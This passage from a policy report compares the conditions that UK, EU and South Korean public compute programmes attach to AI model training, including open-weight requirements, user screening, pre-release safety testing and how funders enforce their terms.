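In the third case, a user copies a model from Isambard-AI to a commercial cloud and fine-tunes it there, which means training it further for a new purpose. Most of the terms no longer apply, because the user is not working on the machine and the new weights are not a result of using it. Export-control duties still cover the original project's output. Users must also make "every reasonable effort" to ensure that knowledge and intellectual property from Isambard-AI serve the purposes in Schedule 4. This clause is the most likely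 to apply, but those purposes include AI safety and academic research in general, so it would rarely settle whether a particular use was allowed. The Bristol centre would also have no logs of the new work. If a stranger downloaded the published weights and fine-tuned them, the terms would not apply, because the stranger never agreed to them. A licence on the weights could restrict what strangers do, but the terms do not require one.

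### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. UKRI's 2023 grant terms listed it, under its earlier name of Frontier Model Taskforce, among the public bodies that Isambard-AI would serve. When the first 168 chips started running in 2024, the supplier HPE expected the institute to train generative models on the machine, according to Labmate Online's *Powerful supercomputer to advance AI research in UK*. Williams and Alam's slides from April 2024 gave shares for other bodies but listed the institute without a figure.

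This suggests the government at least planned to reserve some time for the institute. The Bristol centre's December 2026 list of allocating bodies does not include the institute, which may now get its hours through the ministry or may no longer have a separate share.

Neither the standard terms nor the published guidance for Rapid Access, the 2026 open call or the cloud pilot requires anyone to submit a model to the institute. The award conditions in UKRI's offer letters could contain such a duty, but the guidance would probably mention something so important to applicants. The closest provision lets the university request information about a user's Material and share it with UKRI. Officials might get a copy of a model that way, but the developer would not have to delay its release or help anyone test it.

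A testing condition could give the institute access it otherwise has to negotiate. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. UKRI already has a way to hold back computing time. Under the Innovator route, teams that had not first used a smaller award had to spend a month proving their project was feasible before they received all their hours. UKRI could make later hours depend on a safety test in the same way. The largest AIRR allocation is about 1/250 of the compute that went into Grok 4, so the condition would mostly affect small or specialised models. Biological models like the one in the second case would probably be the most important of these to test.

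## European supercomputer time in exchange for open models

Start-ups can train AI models on the European Union's supercomputers for free and keep the models private. But the winners of two EU competitions, who received large allocations of computing time, had to publish a model in return. The first competition also allowed winners to publish only their research findings.

### What ordinary users owe

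EuroHPC JU oversees 19 AI Factories, each of which combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help companies and researchers use it. *The European Union's AI Factories* (Lemke and Schneider, 2025) describes three access routes. Playground gives beginners a small amount of time within two working days. Fast Lane offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months, and Large Scale offers more than that over up to a year. Small AI companies pay nothing, while other businesses can pay per use, according to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*. Industrial users can have up to 30% of the machine time that EuroHPC controls (ADR Association, 2025).

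EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list three duties that users generally accept, though each call can have its own conditions:

- They acknowledge the machine in related publications.
- They contribute to events that publicise the results.
- They submit a report when the allocation ends.

None of these duties restricts what a company does with its model. If Tern, the hypothetical start-up, were European, it could apply through Large Scale for its 700,000 GPU-hours, train its model and sell it to hospitals, which the British terms might not allow.

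The light terms suit a program that is trying to attract companies. A presentation from EU Space (2026) advertises fast access with "minimal administrative overhead". Lemke and Schneider doubt that this is enough to draw companies in, because commercial clouds let customers add capacity on demand and research institutions dominate the partnerships behind most of the factories. If EuroHPC also asked for model weights, a start-up that can afford a commercial cloud might well choose that instead.

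Scientists face a stronger openness condition. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, any European organisation can apply for time to do "Open Science research", meaning research whose results it makes openly available. EuroHPC JU (2025) opened a separate call for scientific AI projects, with a stated focus on ethical AI, which grants six months of access at a time. Reviewers judge proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. None of these criteria specifically covers the dangers of a finished model, though a reviewer could raise those dangers under one of them.

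The final report is the easiest requirement to enforce. IZUM's *EuroHPC Access*, the guide to the Slovenian machine Vega, gives project leaders three months to submit it and warns that they may be disqualified if they do not. Like Empire AI's similar rule, this penalty matters mostly to users who intend to apply again.

### The Large AI Grand Challenge

The first competition began in November 2023. AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that runs AI contests, organised it with the European Commission and EuroHPC. Cineca's *"Large AI Grand Challenge" Apply now!* required each entrant to be a single small or medium-sized company established in the EU, with experience of large models and a purely civil project. Each of the four winners would get €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI in Finland or Leonardo in Italy. They had twelve months to train a language model with at least 30 billion parameters.

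Leonardo's chips are a version of the A100, which peaks at about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40% of that peak, 2 million GPU-hours give roughly 9 × 10^23 operations, slightly less than Tern's run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so this is enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on about 5 trillion tokens. Buying the same number of operations on rented H100s at $2 an hour would cost about $1.3 million, so the computing time was worth more than four times the cash.

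The Commission announced the winners in June 2024. According to LUMI, they were Lingua Custodia, a French company that makes language software for finance; Unbabel, a Portuguese translation company; Tilde, a Latvian company working on translation and chatbots for Baltic and Slavic languages; and Textgain, a Belgian company that analyses hate speech. EuroHPC then allocated another 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona to the fifth-placed entrant, Multiverse Computing of Spain, which planned to train an efficient language model with methods inspired by quantum computing.

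CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* reports that each of the five companies had to either make its model available at the end under an open-source licence limited to non-commercial use or publish its research findings. According to LUMI's announcement, they were only "expected to" do so.

The licence wording is odd because the standard definition of open source does not allow a ban on commercial use. In practice, it probably meant that researchers could download the model while the company kept the right to sell it. A winner that wanted to keep its weights private had an even easier option, which was to publish a technical paper, as many AI companies do without being asked.

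Tilde released its model, TildeOpen, which has more than 30 billion parameters. Lemke and Schneider reported in October 2025 that Tilde trained it on LUMI and JUPITER, a newer machine in Germany. JUPITER was not part of the prize, so Tilde seems to have needed more public computing time than the contest gave it.

It is much harder to tell whether the other four companies met the condition. AI-BOOST's own account, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, ends in August 2024, two months after the award ceremony, and lists no finished models. A company with no public model may have broken the terms, or it may have taken the option of publishing its findings instead.

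The organisers could probably have required every winner to publish its model's weights. They received 94 complete applications for four prizes, so even if most applicants had refused this condition, the organisers might still have found four good teams that accepted it.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The second competition opened in February 2026, with one prize and no publish-only option. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026) summarises the rules.

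| | Large AI Grand Challenge | Frontier AI Grand Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | Four, plus a smaller fifth award | One |
| Compute | 2 million GPU-hours for each of the four | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year |
| Cash | €250,000 for each of the four | None listed |
| Minimum size of model | 30 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| Who could enter | Single small or medium-sized companies established in the EU | Companies established and controlled in the EU, with academic partners if they wished |
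| What the winner publishes | The model, for non-commercial use, or research findings | The model's weights and architecture |

EuroHPC JU (2026) does not convert the 2.5% into GPU-hours. According to Lemke and Schneider, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 together have about 28,500 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. Using 2.5% of them for a year would provide roughly 6.2 million GPU-hours, or about 9 × 10^24 operations at the usual efficiency. That is nine times the compute used for Tern's run and less than a fiftieth of that used for Grok 4's. Renting it would cost about $12 million. The true figure could be higher, since this estimate leaves out LUMI, Leonardo and any newer machines, or lower if the percentage applies only to EuroHPC's share of each machine.

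The winner would not have enough compute to train a conventional model of the required size very well. A model that used all of its 500 billion parameters for every token could train on only about 3 trillion tokens. The organisers therefore asked for modular designs such as a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network handles each token. If a tenth of the parameters were active at a time, the same compute would cover 30 trillion tokens. Such designs also make the minimum of 400 billion parameters a poor guide to capability, because a developer can raise the total without doing much more training.

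**Openness.** Cineca's summary lists compliance with open science principles, "including open weights and architecture", as a requirement and does not mention training data or code. OpenEuroLLM, a research project that also trains language models on European supercomputers, has a broader standard. The project's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* includes data, documentation, and training and testing code in its definition of "truly open". A researcher with only the weights can run, study and adapt a model, but cannot check which texts it learned from or repeat the training.

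In its call for proposals, *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the European Commission said it expected open models that public authorities, scientists and businesses could use. A non-commercial licence like the one in the first contest would exclude most businesses, so the Commission presumably wants a more permissive licence, though its announcements do not name one.

The winning model must comply fully with the EU AI Act. This condition adds little, since the Act already applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. The estimate of 9 × 10^24 operations is just below this threshold, so the winning model could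 fall on either side, depending on how many hours the developer receives and how much of its own compute it adds. Even above the threshold, the Act leaves the testing to the developer and does not require a government body to examine the model before release.

The competition was open only to companies both established in the EU and under EU control, whereas ordinary EuroHPC users can also come from associated countries such as the UK and Türkiye. A private company had to lead any consortium, and applicants needed a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters. Few European companies have such a record, so the organisers probably had far fewer candidates than in 2024 and less bargaining power to set conditions.

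The public announcements include no milestones, no deadline for releasing the model and no right to take back the prize, though Cineca refers applicants to a separate guide for the detailed terms. The prize seems to consist of computing time and technical help, so the organisers could withhold it only during the year. A cash payment due on publication would have given them some leverage afterwards.

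### EUROPA and what the prize was worth to it

In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. Its members include two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied-research organisation. The Commission's announcement, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), promises an openly available model in all 24 official EU languages. By late October the plan was to release a model with about 500 billion parameters in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news report *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026).

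The same article reports that on 20 October Domyn released Domyn Edge, a much smaller model that it had trained on Leonardo. The model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, which by the six-operations rule took about 3 × 10^23 operations, a thirtieth of the estimated prize. This is evidence that Domyn can train a model on a EuroHPC machine, but not that it can train one more than a hundred times as large.

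Domyn had already worked at roughly the required scale. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* mentions its earlier models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, and describes a business aimed at banks, defence companies and advanced manufacturers. Domyn also has another source of compute in Colosseum, a supercomputer it built with Nvidia in southern Italy. *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised about $1.1 billion in August 2026, roughly 90% of it debt, to expand Colosseum. Renting the compute offered as the prize would cost about $12 million, or about 1% of the amount raised.

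Domyn therefore probably had reasons to accept the openness condition beyond needing the computing time. Winning may have helped it raise the money and may also help it attract customers. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, named the two main obstacles as investment and persuading European companies to adopt home-grown systems. A free model with the Commission's backing is good advertising for a company that can charge banks to adapt and run it. If that is Domyn's plan, it might have published a large model even without the contest, in which case the condition achieved less than it appears to. The contest may still have changed the model, for example by requiring it to cover all 24 languages.

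### Should funders require open weights?

The main argument for the requirement is that the public has paid for the training and should be able to use the result. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so one training run can serve every hospital, ministry and small company with the machines to run it. They can keep their data in-house, adapt the model to their own work and avoid depending on one supplier's prices. The benefits are probably largest for languages with few speakers, which commercial developers have less reason to serve well.

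Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. A company can change a model it hosts or cut off access to it, but researchers who have the weights can examine the model's internal workings, repeat an experiment years later on the same version, and publish unwelcome results without the developer's cooperation. Openness is also easy for a funder to check, because it can see whether the weights are online, whereas it would need an audit to find out whether a company is guarding them properly.

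The main objection to requiring open release is that nobody can recall published weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter, block a customer or withdraw the model if it discovers a problem. It loses these options once others have copied the weights, and anyone with modest resources can train the model further to remove its refusals. Testing therefore has to happen before release, because a later test can warn people about a danger but cannot undo the release.

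An openness condition is awkward because the parties sign the contract before the model exists and cannot know what it will be able to do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, and proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use. A compute contract could use similar tiers. The developer would give the finished model to an independent tester and publish the weights if the results stayed below an agreed level of danger. Otherwise, the developer would give access only to vetted researchers or run the model on its own machines for approved users, and the funder would accept either as compliance.

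The tester would have to be independent of both the company and the funder. A company that regretted its promise to publish could exaggerate the danger to keep a valuable model private, while a funder that had promised the public an open model would be tempted to play it down. Neither competition's public announcements include such a step.

Defenders of open release can reply that EUROPA's model should be compared with models people can already download. *Beyond the Binary* says that open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months. If an equally capable model is already public when EUROPA's comes out in 2027, releasing another adds little risk. It also adds less benefit, since European companies could already have used the earlier model. EUROPA would still add better coverage of European languages and a supplier under EU control, neither of which makes the model noticeably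 more dangerous. The case for requiring open weights therefore looks fairly strong for a general language model some way behind the frontier, and a test before release would cost little compared with the training.

The case is weaker for specialised scientific models. A small model trained on biological data may have no public equivalent, so releasing it could make a capability public for the first time. Such a project would probably apply through EuroHPC's open science route, which asks users to make their results open.

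Requiring open weights can also conflict with a funder's commercial aims. Germany's innovation agency SPRIND is running a €125 million contest to build up to three frontier AI laboratories, with as much as €1 billion in later funding for the winners, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*. SPRIND wants the laboratories to find a new technical approach instead of catching up with OpenAI. Compulsory publication could defeat the purpose of such a contest, because private investors would be less likely to back a laboratory that had to give away its main discovery. The EU has a better reason to ask for open weights in the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, because it wants a model that others can build on. It also plans to offer free computing time for open models at its much larger gigafactories. South Korea requires open release in its model competition too,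 even though it wants the winners to become strong companies.

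## The EU's AI gigafactories: the state as a guaranteed customer

AI gigafactories are a planned type of European data centre, large enough to train and run very large AI models. Private consortia will build and operate them, with the EU and its member states as guaranteed customers. The EU and member states can therefore set conditions both in their contracts with operators and in the terms on which users get the computing time that public bodies buy.

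The legal basis is the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which took effect in January. The detailed terms are in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), dated July.

### Seven sites in two sizes

EuroHPC wants up to four medium-sized gigafactories with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents each and up to three large ones with at least 100,000 each. It estimates that JUPITER, the most powerful machine in the existing AI Factories, has about 24,000. The largest known private site has fifteen times as many H100-equivalents as a large gigafactory would.

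Each consortium will build in two phases. Within 18 months of signing the contract, a medium-sized site must have 25,000 H100-equivalents in operation and a large one 40,000. The second phase, which expands the sites to full size, depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. The EU has committed €1 billion to the first phase across all seven projects and tentatively plans another €4 billion for the second.

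Each bid needed a written promise of funding from the host country. In March 2026, Germany's AI industry association, KI Bundesverband (2026), signed a letter asking that states be allowed to pay in stages, as construction or sales progressed, because rigid terms might reduce the number of countries taking part. The companies behind a bid needed a combined annual turnover above €200 million and recent experience of building and running a data centre of at least 5 megawatts. The experience requirement is low, since a large gigafactory will need 150 megawatts.

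Bidding closed on 12 November 2026. Four days later, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reported a joint bid by Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and Skeleton, which makes energy-storage systems. The German cloud company Polarise (2026) had said in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium. Before the deadline, Portugal was also preparing a bid for the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). That would be enough to match the EU's first payment for a large site. The European Commission expects EuroHPC to choose the winners by early 2027, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

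### What up to €2 billion buys at a large site

The regulation let EuroHPC either pay part of the construction cost and own a matching part of the machine for at least five years, or promise to buy computing time. The tender uses the second option. Payments start only when a site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, so the public loses little if a consortium never finishes building. But public bodies will own no chips and can only claim computing hours.

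For a large site, the EU would pay up to €200 million for the first phase and up to €800 million for the expansion. One or more states must at least match each payment. In each phase, the EU's payment may not exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion, a consortium would therefore have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment (€1 billion ÷ 0.17). EuroHPC expects a gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion to develop, build and operate. A €5 billion site could receive at most €850 million from the EU, even if all the money went on equipment, so only an unusually expensive site would receive the maximum.

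Together the EU and the states could pay the equivalent of 34% of the equipment cost, but they would not necessarily get 34% of the chips, because the regulation makes access time proportional to what each public body spends, and the hourly price has to cover electricity, staff, software and interest as well as equipment. The table assumes maximum payments, matched exactly by the states, with five years of purchases at €2 per H100-equivalent hour.

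| Large site | First phase | After expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size in H100-equivalents | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Payment by states | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Equipment spending needed for the full EU payment | €1.2 billion | €5.9 billion |
| GPU-hours bought by the public side | 200 million | 1 billion |
| Same hours as chips in constant use | 4,600 | 22,800 |
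| Public share of the site | 11% | 23% |

The public share of the finished site depends heavily on the hourly price. It would be 15% at €3 and would reach 34% only if the price fell to about €1.34. Public bodies are buying managed services instead of bare chips, which pushes the price up, but the tender also calls for large volume discounts, and price counts towards bidders' scores.

One billion GPU-hours over five years would cover nearly three training runs the size of Grok 4's, but the public side could not use all of its hours for training. In the first contract for a large site, about 40% of the time is for ready-made services, such as access to models that the site hosts. The operator will also schedule public work alongside other customers' work. If a public body needs one large block of chips to train a model, the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide it.

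### Conditions on the site

Every consortium needs a coordinator based in the EU and controlled by EU companies or citizens. The tender defines control as decisive influence by any route, including veto rights, board appointments and financial ties, so a European shell company with a foreign parent would not qualify. The coordinator must lead the project as well as sign the papers. Other members can come from any OECD country and several other partner countries, so an American company can join a consortium but cannot lead it.

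The site must be in an EU member state. Staff of the coordinator or the host must run its core systems from within the EU, and operational data, including logs, must stay there under EU jurisdiction. The operator may not subcontract core technical work to companies established outside the EU. By the fourth year of operation, it should be using a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software.

EuroHPC applies the rules on the coordinator and the location as pass-or-fail tests. It scores the quality of bidders' plans for data location, user screening and public oversight as award criteria, but the minimum requirements are mandatory throughout the contract.

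The screening rule covers everyone who uses the site. Companies and researchers from outside the EU can apply, but the operator must check their requests. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a preliminary presentation for bidders, limits users to the same "like-minded countries" as consortium members.

Each gigafactory will also have a public governance body, with one representative from the Commission and one from each national authority that buys time there. The operator manages the site but needs this body's approval before it can do any of the following:

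- give access to a foreign organisation that might raise concerns about the EU's security or strategic interests
- make a substantial change to the site's ownership, control or finances, or move critical assets out of the EU
- significantly change the site's strategic purpose

The body will monitor who uses the site and how the operator screens them. If it finds the screening inadequate, it "may suggest" further measures. That is much weaker than its power to refuse a risky customer the operator brings to it, so the arrangement depends on the operator recognising which customers are risky.

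The ownership rule, the screening and the approvals all add some constraint, because a private data centre in the EU would not normally accept them. The duties to comply with the EU AI Act and data-protection law add much less.

One security condition is in tension with the aim of European control. The tender says the core infrastructure should be immune from foreign laws that reach into the EU, but the presentation says operators who buy American chips must comply with any US restrictions on their use. Almost every site will probably buy such chips. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) noted that the hardware would remain American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. If the United States barred companies from a certain country from using the newest Nvidia chips, a gigafactory would apparently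 have to turn them away even if its governance body wanted to admit them.

### Conditions on users of the public share

The EU and the member states each control the hours they pay for. Under the regulation, the EU's hours are for users who live or are based in a member state or in a country associated with certain EU funding programs. They are free for public bodies, for some EU-backed research by companies, and for the "private innovation activities" of small and growing companies. As on EuroHPC's existing machines, a European start-up like the hypothetical Tern could probably train its model for free and keep the weights private. EuroHPC JU told bidders in an earlier set of answers that each state decides how to use its own hours.

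The regulation has one provision that ties free computing time to openness. Article 12b(11) allows EuroHPC to give some of the EU's hours to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". EuroHPC would choose the projects through an EU-wide competition like the recent Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The winners' models must be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. That wording seems to rule out a licence that bans commercial use, but it does not specify whether winners must publish weights, code or training data.

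These competitions could produce larger models than the EU has paid for so far. At €2 per GPU-hour, the EU's half of the first-phase purchase at one large site is 20 million GPU-hours a year, of which about 12 million would be suitable for training. At the usual efficiency, those 12 million hours provide about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the estimated compute in the Frontier AI Grand Challenge prize. This is also above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, so the developer would have to test the model for dangerous behaviour. The regulation does not add an independent test before release, even though this is the only group of users whose models must be open.

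EuroHPC's governing board can still add such a condition, since it sets the terms for the EU's hours, with separate rules for strategic and security-related projects, and the sites may not open until 2028. According to the presentation, public buyers may also resell or sublicense their hours. A ministry could offer free time to a company that agreed to publish its weights, or a discount to one that let a government institute test its model. Neither condition would cost the operator anything, since it gets the same payment whoever uses the hours.

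### Large commercial customers

Commercial customers will use most of each site, and they face far fewer conditions. The tender allows a consortium to sign up "anchor customers", large buyers that commit early and make the project easier to finance. Its example is hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies. Anchor customers can run their part of the site themselves and sell services from it to their own clients. The rules on European control and data location do not apply to those services.

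The tender requires operators to screen the final users of all the site's capacity "without exception", including capacity that an anchor customer manages or resells.

Suppose an American cloud company rents 30,000 of the first 40,000 H100-equivalents at a large site. It resells some to a German drug company and some to a laboratory outside the EU. The cloud company may handle the drug company's data under its own rules, so an American court might be able to demand the data even though the chips are in Europe. The laboratory has to pass the site's screening, and if its work might affect European security, the governance body has to approve it.

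The operator can screen the laboratory only if it knows that the laboratory exists. The cloud company holds the customer list and may not want to share it with a European operator that also sells cloud services. The tender leaves the method to the bidders. The operator could use the rental contract to require the cloud company to disclose its customers, or it could have the cloud company do the checks and then audit them. Either way, the operator would need continuing cooperation from the cloud company, its largest customer, and would be in a weak position to insist on it.

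The exemption might be narrower than it looks because, according to the presentation, the operator must keep "all data" within the EU, with no exception for anchor customers. But the presentation was not binding, and EuroHPC said the tender would prevail if the two differed. Keeping data in the EU also does not protect it from a foreign court with jurisdiction over the company holding it.

The screening covers who the users are but not what their models can do. The United States is an OECD country, so an American frontier developer could probably rent part of a gigafactory. The regulation and the tender's minimum requirements would not make it publish anything or let a government body test its model, though it would have to obey the AI Act if it offered the model in the EU.

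The screening rule shows that the authorities can extend a condition to every customer at a site when they think it is important enough. They could have done the same with a duty to report very large training runs, for example. Bidders might have objected that this would drive anchor customers to other data centres, but they accepted that risk with the screening.

### What the authorities can do about a breach

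The main contract with each site is called a hosting agreement in the regulation. In the tender, it is a framework contract lasting six and a half years, under which public bodies order computing time through smaller contracts. According to the presentation, the operator can claim payment at the end of each quarter for services delivered, and the EU's courts settle disputes. The operator may not transfer its chips elsewhere without consent from EuroHPC and the national authorities. By 31 January each year, the host must send EuroHPC's governing board an audit report and data on the use of the EU's computing hours.

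The presentation lists no specific penalties. EuroHPC had earlier told bidders that failing to complete the agreed project "would likely trigger penalty clauses" or termination. That answer covers only failure to build, and the contract may deal differently with an operator that builds the site but screens its users badly. The presentation also lists no duty to test models. Ready-made services at the sites can include safety filters and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act, but these are optional for users.

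Quarterly payment after delivery gives public buyers more leverage than a grant would, because they can withhold payment for hours a site does not supply instead of having to claw money back. They have less leverage over other breaches, since an operator that has delivered every public hour on time has a good claim to its fee even if it failed to screen someone else's customers.

The largest commercial customer would also pay the operator more than the public side would. In the first phase at a large site, the public side would pay €80 million a year. The American cloud company in the example above would pay about €525 million a year for its 30,000 chips at the same hourly price. If the two made conflicting demands, the operator would have a strong financial reason to side with the cloud company, unless it thought it might lose the whole public contract and the second-phase money.

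That money is probably the strongest means of enforcement. At a large site, it could be worth up to €1.6 billion from the EU and the states together, and the tender makes later stages depend on whether the consortium has met its obligations. But the EU has not yet secured its half, and an operator that doubts the money will arrive has less reason to meet its obligations.

### The dispute over American customers and European demand

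During negotiations on the regulation, European governments in the Council of the EU tightened the rules for companies from countries outside EuroHPC that want to join a consortium.

A company that the membership rules bar from joining a consortium can still rent compute from it. An American cloud provider may even prefer to be a customer, since it would avoid the construction risk and most of the sovereignty terms.

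The case for letting these companies in is financial. Private money has to cover at least two-thirds of the equipment cost, plus the buildings and running costs, and lenders want to see signed customers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites a Commission assessment which found that European data-centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts secure a faster return. If the tender had excluded such customers, some consortia might have failed to raise the money, and the public would have had no computing hours to buy at those sites.

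Open Future, a European digital policy think tank, points out that the scheme could end up relying on the companies whose dominance it was meant to reduce. To address this, the tender requires consortia that start with a few large customers to present a "time-bound strategy" for reaching more European ones. But the minimum requirements don't limit the share of a site that one foreign company may rent, so each bidder can choose its own targets. EuroHPC could enforce those targets by writing them into the contract and releasing the second-phase money only to sites that meet them.

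Open Future also objects to the scale. It argues that by paying for very large sites before customers exist, the EU is betting that European AI will need this kind of infrastructure and is steering developers towards it. Smaller or more specialised facilities might suit many developers better.

The public share should be easy to fill. When the UK offered start-ups free supercomputer time, applicants asked for 67 million GPU-hours within three months. At €2 per GPU-hour, the EU and the states would buy about 200 million hours a year across all seven sites in the first phase. But requests for free hours are poor evidence of how many European companies would pay for the other 80–90% of the capacity.

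The two-phase design offers some protection against overbuilding. If the first chips sit unused, or if American cloud companies rent most of them, the EU can decline to pay for the expansion. But the sites would have to run for a year or two before the EU could know this, and the tender allows it to sign the expansion contracts as soon as the next budget provides the money.

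## South Korea's model competition: computing power granted in stages

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT gives teams of AI developers free use of chips for about six months at a time. After each stage it evaluates their models, drops at least one team and gives the rest more computing power. The ministry started the competition in 2025 so that Korean teams would design and train their own foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other firms can adapt. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs the country's main search engine, for using components of an existing model.

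### What the ministry offered

The ministry chose five teams in August 2025, led by Naver Cloud, the mobile operator SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the games company offshoot NC AI and the start-up Upstage. Kakao, KT and Motif Technologies were among the unsuccessful applicants, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. The chips on offer for the first stage were 512 Nvidia B200s or 1,024 H100s.

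A team with 1,024 H100s for six months has about 4.5 million GPU-hours, over six times what Tern, the hypothetical start-up, needs. At the usual 40% efficiency, those hours give 6.4 × 10^24 operations, about 70% of the estimated compute in the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge prize and roughly 1/80 of the compute used for Grok 4. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs* put the cost of renting 1,000 chips for one team at 31 billion won for the second half of 2025. For the third stage, a ministry official estimated about 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team (안, 2026, in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*).

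The teams also got training data. The ministry planned to spend 10 billion won on shared datasets and 20 billion won on broadcast video, and each team received another 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets. Only Upstage asked for help with staff, so the government agreed to pay the salaries and research costs of researchers the company recruited abroad. All five teams could use the name "K-AI Company".

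Two of the competitors, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, also rented chips to the project, so the ministry gave them none for their own models in the first year. They would become eligible in the second half of 2026. SK Telecom already planned to train on its own cluster of more than 1,000 B200s. The ministry therefore had much less to withhold from these two in the first stage than from Upstage or NC AI.

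### Four kinds of condition

The performance target is at least 95% of the level of the best global models released in the previous six months. Officials described it from the start as a moving target, since it rises whenever a foreign company releases a better model. Language models must also work in Korean and English. The ministry has never published a formula for the 95%, and at the first evaluation it compared each team with target models the team itself had chosen. By October 2026 the vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, was calling the standard vague, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

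Independence is closer to a pass-or-fail rule. A team must start with initialised weights (starting values that carry nothing over from another model) and form the final weights through its own training. The ministry encourages teams to use open-source software and ideas, but Ryu says they may not free-ride on someone else's training. The rule makes the performance target harder to meet, because a team with 1,000 chips could usually get a better model sooner by building on an existing one.

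The openness condition came partly from the applicants. All five proposed to let other companies use their models commercially, and the ministry said it had rated those plans highly when it chose the teams. Such a licence allows more than the non-commercial one in the EU's first contest. In later evaluations, experts also scored each team's expected impact and its plans to contribute to the Korean AI industry. A team can therefore earn points by offering more openness, but the published scoring does not show how many it would lose by keeping part of its model private.

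Safety counts for very little in the scoring. One of the second-round benchmarks, run by the National Information Society Agency, was worth 15 points out of 100 and covered seven fields, including safety and reliability. If the fields counted equally, those two together were worth about four points. The benchmark hardly separated the four teams, which averaged 13.05 points, with a top score of 13.4. A team with a mediocre safety result could easily make up the difference elsewhere.

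The published criteria also don't require a team to submit its model to the Korea AI Safety Institute before release. The institute's tasks include identifying models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or could escape human oversight (Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment*). Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that the institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, none of them before release, and that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving unreleased models. The ministry first published the results of an evaluation in December 2025, for a model from Kakao, which had failed to get into the competition (MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*).

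The competition could supply the missing channel by contract. Teams already have to present a model for evaluation at each stage. The ministry could let the institute examine it at the same time and make the next allocation of computing power depend on the team's cooperation. The tests would probably find little new in a general model well behind the frontier, but the institute would gain practice and the teams would get used to the procedure before they built anything more dangerous.

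### The first cut and the borrowed encoders

The teams presented their first models at the end of December 2025, and the ministry announced the results on 15 January. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7 for the five teams (The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). The ministry had planned to eliminate one team but eliminated two. It dropped NC AI for its low scores and Naver Cloud for failing the independence rule.

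Naver's model handled video and sound as well as text. Such models usually have encoders, which turn images or audio into numbers the language part can process. Naver had taken the weights of its video and audio encoders from an existing open model and left them frozen, meaning that it did not train them further. At a briefing translated by Inven Global in *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, the ministry said that using outside encoders was common practice, but the problem was that Naver had used the weights unchanged.

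The evidence came from Naver's own technical report, which explicitly described the borrowed weights. Several expert evaluators also criticised them as a technical limitation. After the controversy began, Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones made up only a small part of the system. The ministry did not take this explanation into account because the evaluation had already finished. If Naver really had usable encoders, complying might have taken little effort. It could also have asked the ministry beforehand whether the borrowed ones were acceptable, but it did not.

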